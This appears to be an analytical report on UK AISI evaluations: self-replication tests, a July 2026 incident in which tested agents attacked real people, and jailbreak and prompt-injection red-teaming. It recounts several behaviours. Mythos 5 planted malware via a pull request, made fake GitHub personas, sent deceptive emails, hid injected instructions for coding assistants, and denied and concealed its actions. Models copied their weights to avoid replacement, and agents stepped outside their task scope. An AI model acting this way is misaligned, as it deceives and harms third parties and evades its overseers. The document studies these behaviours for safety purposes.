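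In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy launched the next attack, and no human intervened after the first instruction.

The targets were easy, each with one deliberately planted weakness and no defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared such environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes of weights through a company's network at every step would make a lot of "noise". That objection is weaker for small models on machines that nobody monitors.

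Anthropic looked at machines of that kind, such as cheap television boxes and smart ovens. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when joining them together. The Straits Times reported in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete a simplified chain, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps.

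GLM-5.2 spread through all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, but it was installing a far smaller model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and ran on a separate server because the devices could not hold it. The models that might fit on the devices could not manage the process. Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

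*Self-Replicating Language Models*, from November 2026, examined a narrower skill, writing the code that lets a model replicate. Five of nine flagship models wrote code that produced a working copy of a copy, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models that the researchers ran on their own computers did so.

### How far the simplified tasks can be trusted

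A failure on RepliBench is more informative than a success, because the real task would usually be harder than the simulated one. AISI meant the benchmark to support what it calls an inability argument, in which a developer shows that a system is safe because it lacks a skill it would need to cause harm. The argument works only if AISI has identified every way a model could copy itself and the test has drawn out the model's full ability.

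The 2026 experiments raise doubts about the choice of routes tested in RepliBench. In the 2025 paper, AISI treated identity checks as a significant barrier, since an agent that fails them would struggle to open accounts and pay for computing power. The agents in Palisade's test needed no account because they broke into other people's machines. Some also downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, without anyone suggesting it. Because an open-weight model's weights are public, the defences around a company's servers would not stop an agent from getting them.

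Three people rated 19 studies of dangerous behaviour for an outside review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). They judged that RepliBench measures what it sets out to measure, but advised caution about whether it covers the whole ability to self-replicate and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. None of the 19 studies earned the top rating for whether results would hold outside the laboratory.

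Uuk and colleagues counted RepliBench as evidence against autonomous replication because the models it tested fell short. They called the overall case "speculative" because an experiment by Pan and colleagues had found evidence for replication. The two results conflict less than they seem to. Air and colleagues explained that Pan's agents already had access to the target machine, so they skipped steps that RepliBench includes. Uuk's review also covered only models available up to mid-2025, before Opus 4.6 and most of the other models in the newer tests.

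### Ability and inclination

RepliBench measures whether an agent can do these things when told to, not whether it would choose to. AISI's Trends Report blurred this distinction by defining self-replication as models making copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so", but tracking it with tasks that give the agent explicit instructions. The report found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

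In other experiments, models have tried to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cited one in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when given access to a cluster of machines and put under operational pressure. In another, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning they would be replaced. The researchers designed both situations to bring out such behaviour, so neither shows how often it would occur in ordinary use.

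Anthropic reported a related result in August 2026. It gave three Claude agents competing objectives while they rewrote the same program, and agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Copying malware is much easier than copying a whole model, but the episode shows that an ordinary programming job can lead agents to use harmful methods.

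A model's reluctance can also lower its score on a test of ability. AISI found that some models refused tasks once they noticed that the environment was simulated, and that others skipped parts that seemed unethical. A criminal could remove this reluctance from an open-weight model. In Palisade's test, GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 runs, and its success rate more than doubles when those runs are left out. The higher rate is more relevant to a government worried about criminals, because an agent that someone deliberately releases to copy itself does not need a motive of its own.

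### Saturation and use by others

The 11 evaluations in the Trends Report may now be close to saturation, the point at which the best models score too high for the tests to distinguish them. Success rose by at least 55 percentage points in about two and a half years, and at that pace would reach roughly 90% by December 2026. The last tasks may be harder than the earlier ones, which would slow the rise, but models' progress on hacking and on Palisade's test has accelerated. Some of the other nine evaluations may have more room for improvement, though AISI expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially because better image generators had come out since it ran the test.

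Once models pass nearly all of RepliBench's tasks, its results can no longer be used to argue that models are unable to copy themselves. To make that argument, a government would need tests of the whole self-replication process against realistic defences. AISI named such tests as a next step in 2025. Palisade and Anthropic have since published tests of the whole process, though with weak defences.

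RepliBench has had more influence as a reference than as a tool. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites it among studies that make the risk of losing control of AI more concrete, but describes them as evidence about components. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reproduces the institute's replication results. This is weak evidence of independent interest, because the institute helps run that report's secretariat.

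Researchers who wanted to test replication tended to build their own tests. *SOCK* (2025), published five months after RepliBench, introduced a benchmark of five tasks, arguing that no standard benchmark tested replication from end to end. The eight models it tested completed 26 of 40 model-task combinations. Palisade and Anthropic also designed their own experiments. It is unclear whether any developer reports RepliBench scores for its models.

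Developers also have less reason to do so than when AISI began the project. Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026, and OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer affects releases. Neither company would therefore have to delay a model because of a high RepliBench score alone.

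## The July 2026 incident in which agents under test targeted real people

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that the institute was testing for hacking skill targeted people who had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, an agent based on Claude Mythos 5, an invitation-only Anthropic model, tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to argue for it. The attempt failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. The institute has since studied why the agents did this and changed how it runs dangerous tests.

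### What the agents did

The exercise compared an existing cyber range with a new one. In each run, an agent had to break into the range and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, reports 19 actions outside the scope of the test across 122 runs with seven models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
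| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore overstepped in 21% of its runs. If the runs had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. But one agent published its GitHub login details and left instructions for other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them, so some runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one had. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single agent's long campaign, so the 21% is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would overstep in another test.

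According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, that campaign began when the agent mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and network records. It opened fake GitHub accounts and submitted a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) that looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained hidden malware. This is a *supply-chain attack*, in which the attacker tampers with software at its source so that the victims install the malware themselves.

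A second fake account posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. The agent also sent the developers deceptive emails and hid instructions in the pull request for any AI coding assistant that might read it, a technique called prompt injection. When another GitHub user called the change malicious, the agent denied it, swapped in a new version of the malware and claimed to have fixed an accident. The agent had written in its reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

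GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were milder. It opened accounts with six internet services, getting past several checks meant to keep out bots. It also placed attack tools, which were aimed at the range, on the public internet. The attack failed because no real system would contact the server as the agent had set it up. In four runs, Mythos 5 exposed its tools in a similar way.

### Detection and what stopped the attempts

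On the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the activity began, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. Staff found the pull request, stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. The alert came from general network monitoring, because the institute had no system for watching the agents' actions as they happened. If the agent had not needed Tor, it might have carried on for longer.

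The supply-chain attack failed because the project's maintainer refused the code and a member of the public, who distrusted it, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledged that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance, because no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent. GitHub helped AISI remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted.

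The agents never broke out of their sandbox, and they had no need to, because the institute had left the internet open to them.

### The causes the institute named

AISI attributes the incident partly to the agents, which kept looking for new approaches when they failed at a hard task. The other causes in its account were its own choices or mistakes.

The institute had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had judged the risk of doing so acceptable for earlier models, and admitted that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block help with hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Both practices were common among evaluators.

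In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task could not be solved within its limits, which left it to either give up or exceed them. The faulty prompt does not explain every case, because in other runs agents had the instructions they needed and still exceeded the limits.

Finally, nobody had told the agents to keep their activity off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. The institute had not thought this clearly necessary for models with alignment training. However, The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI believed both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions involved going online in ways the main prompt prohibited. The institute later published the instructions from the Mythos 5 run. They put several parts of the range off limits but do not mention the internet, which supports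 the institute's account at least for that model.

### Replaying the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, run at the institute in October, of whether Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook the developers for characters in a simulation. If so, correcting that error should have stopped it.

The researchers used *compaction*, which condenses the earlier record of a long run into a summary. They took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona", which the summary had used for real people. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the developers were not authorised targets and that the attack would have consequences for real people.

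From this starting point, the model either continued the task for up to 50 turns or answered a direct question about the developer. A second model, with no internet connection, made up realistic results for every command. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 per model. They counted an attack as continuing if the agent harmed the developer, tried to, or prepared to.

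Once about four clarifications were in place, Mythos 5 stated more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in every replay.

A direct order worked much better. When the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%), down from 100%. Järviniemi and colleagues were concerned that it continued at all, but the drop suggests that the lack of clear limits in July helped cause the incident.

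One weakness of the experiment is that the edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model had contradictory notes. The contradiction cannot fully explain why the model continued the attack, since Claude Opus 5.5 received the same notes and never continued it.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said the attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Asking about harm may also prompt a model to consider harm when it otherwise would not. The share of replays with an attack that included any explicit reasoning about harm ranged from 11% to 57% across models.

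Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for concluding that the developer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant as evidence, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial. The team identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 used them more than weaker Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

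Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training that rewards models for finishing tasks may encourage it. They could not test this because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model. Their evidence also relies heavily on what models write about themselves, which may not reflect why the models act as they do.

### GPT-6 Astra and 100 simulated scenarios

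The replays all start from one agent's run, so they are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. The institute had already built a broader test in September, with 100 simulated hacking challenges. In most of them, the agent starts with a summary of failed attempts and finds what appears to be internet access. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran this test on OpenAI's model before its public release. GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

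The October study extended the test to eight models and found slightly higher figures for two of the OpenAI models. The last column gives the main reason that appeared in a model's reasoning when it did not complete an attack.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
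| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same inclinations might get past the obstacles. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the record became too long for the model. Mythos 5's 60% is not comparable with the 21% in July, because the institute wrote these scenarios to draw out the behaviour, and most of the July runs involved no attack on an outside project.

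Souly and colleagues looked more closely at the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often in early tests. The model asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of these runs, and each time it received Inspect's standard automatic reply, which tells an agent to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated the reply as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written it. The older OpenAI models never asked. The test is partly at fault, because a message meant to keep an agent working can easily be read as consent. Evaluators could remove the ambiguity with a reply that refuses permission.

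Stating the limits helped here too. After the team added one sentence to explain that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

The main reason to doubt the GPT-6 Astra results is that the model often noticed it was in a simulation. In the October study, it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it judged that nobody could be hurt. Souly and colleagues replied that it sometimes attacked targets it had just described as probably real. Some of the errors it cited as signs of fakery also did not exist. For example, it miscounted a 64-character code as having 63 characters. They also argued that an agent that ignores the limits of its task is disobeying instructions even in a simulation. That is true, but such disobedience is weaker evidence of what the model would do to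 a real person.

OpenAI has already included results from an early version of the test in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document that accompanies the model. That version's simulation was less realistic, so its results are less reliable than the later ones.

### Anthropic's analysis and the newer models

Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses of the incident on the same day in October. Kumari reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the run, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Anthropic said the safeguards on its general-release models would have flagged the behaviour. The institute and Anthropic shared transcripts and discussed their findings as they worked, so they did not reach their shared conclusions fully independently.

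By then Anthropic had changed its mind about some similar incidents involving its own models. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, after a partner mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic first treated these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and attributed the conduct to "biased reasoning", meaning that the models read the evidence in whatever way justified their actions, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task.

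In the worst of these cases, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. When Anthropic replayed the run, making the environment look more real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that the environment was real. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the case because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at risk. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught it.

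Anthropic stressed that in its own incidents Claude had not coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal its actions. But in the institute's test, Mythos 5 agents passed accounts to one another, and one edited its earlier GitHub activity to make it look harmless.

The institute and Anthropic agree that newer Claude models attack less often, but disagree about why. Anthropic thinks better training is responsible. It found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of that training. Järviniemi and colleagues were unwilling to credit better alignment, because the newer models are also much better at recognising when their conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of runs, and its successors did so far more often.

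Anthropic's training experiment is the more direct evidence, since it changed the training and measured the results. But a model might recognise the separate test as well. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In the institute's scenarios, the same two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The two tests measured slightly different things, but the wide gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on the scenario's details.

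### A failure of containment or a discovery about models

One interpretation is that the institute simply failed to contain its test. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" while running models with their safety filters off. The agents could reach strangers only because the institute let them, and a few firm instructions might have prevented most of the trouble. Incidents elsewhere support this view. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 altered a real website's database after an outside tester mistakenly gave it internet access, and Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments.

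The other reading is that the incident revealed something about the models. Five of them took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs under the same broad conditions, while Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs. The faulty prompts and shared accounts complicate that comparison. The replays are better evidence because every model started from the same point with the same information, and Mythos 5 still stood out. The Insider reported that a researcher at CivAI, a Californian non-profit, concluded from the deception that Anthropic has less control over its models than it thinks.

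Both readings are largely right. Poor containment explains how an agent could reach a real developer, and the model's behaviour explains why it tried to deceive one. The institute could have prevented the incident without any change to Mythos 5, but its new precautions protect only its own tests. A business that gives an agent a long task and an internet connection would still depend on the model's conduct and its developer's safeguards.

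Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* quoted the institute as calling the episode "a serious security incident", while the institute's own report also described the behaviour as precisely what it exists to uncover. The second description is generous, because the July test measured hacking skill and the institute learned of the deception through a network alarm. It deserves more credit for disclosing the incident within about a week and turning it into a test that other models have now taken.

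All of this evidence comes from hacking exercises, in which the agent's job is to attack something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and Järviniemi and colleagues make no claim about other kinds of work. They advise evaluators not to excuse a model's actions because it said it was in a simulation, since Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking a real person.

### Changes to testing and the outside review

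In August, AISI promised that staff would have to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. It also planned live monitoring that could block an agent's actions, and checks that every task could be solved by the intended route. iTnews reported that AISI searched about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed. By October, the tighter limits on internet access and the live monitoring were in use.

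The Zero Energy tests, published in December, followed the new approach. Help Net Security reported that their set-up error came from a wrongly configured router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the range. Because the internet was off, the error could not expose outsiders to the agents.

Real attackers can go online for tools and information, so a test with the network closed may underestimate what a model can do. Live monitoring would allow some access, but Anthropic's experience suggests that a monitor, unlike network controls, could be misled if it relies on the agent's own account of its actions.

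METR is the intended outside reviewer. In August, AISI was working out the scope of the review with METR, and by late October it was sharing transcripts and access. A separate agreement between METR and Anthropic covers Anthropic's four incidents. It runs for an initial eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR.

An outside review is especially useful because the detailed analyses published in October came from the organisation that ran the test and the company that made the model. With the full transcripts, METR could check whether the institute's count of 19 actions is complete. It could also find out how many of Mythos 5's nine runs had a faulty prompt or used an account left by an earlier agent, which would show how far the 21% reflects the model rather than the test.

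## Tests of safeguards against misuse

The institute ran its July tests with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. Its red team instead leaves a model's safeguards on and tries to get past them. By the end of 2025 the team had succeeded against every system it had tested, although the best-defended ones took hours instead of minutes. In 2026 it also got past the safeguards of two OpenAI models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they changed their products after the institute reported flaws, which is unusually direct evidence of its influence.

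### What the red team measures

A *jailbreak* is a way to get a model to answer a request that its safeguards should stop. The red team looks for *universal jailbreaks*, which work for many different harmful requests. Someone planning a cyber-attack or trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps, so a jailbreak that works for only one request would be of little use to them.

The team measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak and how fully the model then complies. AISI counts a universal jailbreak as strong only if the model's answers are about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. This condition matters because an attack may get past the filters but make the model's answers too poor to be useful.

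OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how a tester can check this, using a jailbreak that the company's own automated search found. With the filters not blocking anything, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking problems. The model solved 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its skill. With the filters blocking, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the filters.

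### Large differences in protection

The Trends Report of December 2025 compared the safeguards of two unnamed systems released six months apart. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. Getting past the second system's took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI attributed the increase to extra layers of defence, such as models that monitor conversations in real time, and to faster repair of known jailbreaks.

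Other comparisons were less encouraging. Xander Davies, the head of the red team, gave rough times for two of them in a talk, and these are in the last two rows of the table. He also repeated the first row's figures in *State of Jailbreaks*.

| Comparison | Better protected | Worse protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart | over 7 hours | 10 minutes |
| One model, biological misuse and other harmful requests | about 5 hours | about 10 minutes |
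| Recent models from different developers | about 5 hours | about 30 minutes |

The type of access also mattered. The safeguards of open-weight models, whose users can remove them, were defeated about as quickly as those of the least protected closed models.

A criminal can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so strong safeguards on one model help only if the others are less capable. AISI makes a similar argument for protecting the most advanced systems first. It expects good safeguards to delay misuse, not prevent it altogether. For hacking, the delay may be no longer than 4 to 7 months, which is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

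### Named models in 2026

In the first 2026 result for a named model, the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to OpenAI's system card. The jailbreak drew out prohibited content for every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several turns. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published by The New York Times in May, probably describes the same test. The newspaper also reported that the team had obtained a step-by-step recipe for a lethal mixture from a system it agreed not to name.

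Six hours is close to the best result for biology in 2025. In the model that Davies used to compare subjects, safeguards outside biology lasted only about 10 minutes, so OpenAI may have since extended serious protection to hacking.

The institute then tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards in response. In every round up to the release in July, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, such as finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them. By the release, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

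OpenAI's figures also suggest that misuse is harder to detect in hacking than in biology. Its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in a difficult test set but only 80.6% of the hacking cases.

In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but a refusal rate on a company's own tests does not measure how long a skilled team would need to devise a new attack.

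### Public competitions with Gray Swan

A public competition can test more ways of attacking AI models than a small team can. In March 2025 Gray Swan AI, a company that runs such competitions, opened a month-long one sponsored by the institute and several leading developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a joint paper by Gray Swan and the institute, reports the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents based on 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces, such as a medical office or an online shop. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

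Automated judges marked the entries, and human experts from the British and American institutes heard appeals. Every model broke its rules on every type of task at least once. The table shows successful attacks as a percentage of user sessions. In a direct attack, the attacker talks to the agent. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a document or an email.

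| Kind of violation | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a harmful objective | 7.0% | not reported |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks worked nearly five times as often as direct ones. They also differ from misuse by a customer, because the person using the agent may be the victim.

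Beaumont misleadingly described the result as 62,000 "vulnerabilities". The figure is the number of successful attempts, many of which reused the same approach on another task or model, so there must be far fewer separate weaknesses. The ease of reuse is itself a concern, since one discovery can threaten products from several companies.

A second competition tested 13 models against indirect attacks only. An attack usually counted as successful only if it made the agent do something harmful and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

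Even a 0.5% success rate is poor protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts. At 8.5%, that would take about eight. Real attackers would probably do worse, because the contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks.

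Gray Swan has kept the contest going. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. Regular rounds with new scenarios are useful because developers can train a model to resist old attacks without making it resistant to new ones.

### Whether more capable models are safer

AISI used the first competition to check whether more capable models are harder to attack. It compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.097).

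R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another can account for. Here it is 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores account for just under 10% of the variation in robustness. The correlation coefficient is the square root of R², or about 0.31. Davies described the relationship as slightly positive, so the more capable models tended to be a little harder to attack. But o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of similar ability, differed substantially in robustness.

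The correlation is imprecise because it covers so few models. If the comparison used the 19 models in the benchmark that Gray Swan built from the competition, the 95% range would run from about −0.17 to 0.67, which is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. Dziemian and colleagues again found only a weak link, in a set of mostly newer models, which makes a strong relationship less likely.

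AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort a developer puts into them. This is plausible, since a 40-fold difference between two systems is far larger than any difference in the capability comparison. However, AISI has not published figures on developers' effort, so its evidence for this conclusion is weaker than its evidence that capability is an unreliable guide to safeguard strength.

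### What developers changed

The fullest account of repairs concerns OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which the institute began testing in May 2025. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the institute.

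In response, OpenAI used universal jailbreaks from the institute to improve its monitoring system and measure the results. It also corrected product settings that had let harmful material pass without triggering moderation, and changed how it enforced some of its policies. Near the end of this work, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing.

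OpenAI also reported that it had fixed two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. The American institute, CAISI, found those flaws.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for harmful content. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic patched several weaknesses. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack instead of fixing the single case. This was the most far-reaching change that either company reported. Anthropic did not separate the British findings from the American ones, so the UK institute's share of the credit is unclear.

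Both developers gave the testers privileges that criminals would not have. OpenAI, for instance, let the institute read the reasoning of its monitoring models and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* acknowledged that the institute's tests had benefited from this access. Such access helps testers find more flaws in less time, but some of those flaws would be very hard for an outsider to discover.

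The companies had reasons to present the collaboration as a success, and they published their accounts on the same day. But a company gains little by inventing failures in its own filters, so the claim that the institute found real flaws is credible. It is harder to confirm that the companies fixed them. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but the institute couldn't check the final safeguards because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration fault.

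The testing of GPT-5.6 gives some evidence of what would have happened without the institute. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also hired four private red-teaming organisations, which worked for more than a month and had much the same inside access as the institute. The institute still found universal jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI did not disclose whether the private testers had found the same ones, but its other testing had clearly not made the institute's work redundant.

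### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of open models

Developers cannot make such repairs to open-weight models that people have already downloaded. One alternative is *training-data filtering*, in which the developer removes dangerous material before training the model. In the Trends Report, AISI cited early evidence that filtering could prevent harmful capabilities while preserving useful ones, but said it was unclear how precise and effective the method would be in practice.

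By October 2026 the institute had tested filtering on open-weight protein models, which are specialised biological tools, not chatbots. It found filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, so someone with the right data might restore what the developer had filtered out.

Filtering could still stop people who lack the data, the skill or the computing power to fine-tune a model. Its value would depend partly on how well governments and laboratories can restrict the dangerous data. The result may not apply to chatbots, since a chatbot with internet access could look up some of what its training left out.

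### How much expert hours can show

Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric". The 40-fold rise is the best-known result, but it compares only two systems, and AISI did not disclose whether they came from the same developer. Attack times for recent models from different developers can differ tenfold (see the table of attack times), so some of the increase may reflect differences between developers rather than six months of progress.

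Another problem is that search times depend partly on luck. If a tester had the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every minute of work, search times would vary so much that a single search per system would be a poor guide to the average. With one search of 10 minutes and another of 420, a 95% range for the true ratio between the two averages would be about 1 to 1,600. The assumption of a constant chance is crude, especially for the first system, where the tester could use a method that was already public. Repeated searches by different experts would make the estimate much more reliable.

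The hours needed to find a jailbreak also depend on who is searching. A novice would need far longer than AISI's experts, who may get faster with practice. If so, the times understate how much the defences have improved. Automation could weaken the measure further, because an attacker might replace expert hours with computing power. In February 2026 AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, others can use it in minutes until the developer fixes it.

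Attack time also doesn't measure how much safeguards hinder honest users. A model that refused every question would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. Anthropic faced a milder form of this trade-off in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses despite its safeguards. The American government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that a new filter blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests.

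The same episode shows that a model can comply with a harmful request without making harm more likely. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same weaknesses, so the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. AISI similarly cautioned that compliant answers in its own results may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use. Both problems appeared in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

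Anthropic has since drafted a scale for the severity of hacking jailbreaks, with input from partner companies. Anthropic would rate each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can obtain it. The institute's tests address the second point by looking for universal jailbreaks, and the time experts need to find a jailbreak partly measures the fourth. The tests provide much less information about the first, which is the closest of the four to actual harm. A developer benefits from low ratings for its own products, so such a scale would be more credible if an independent tester applied it.

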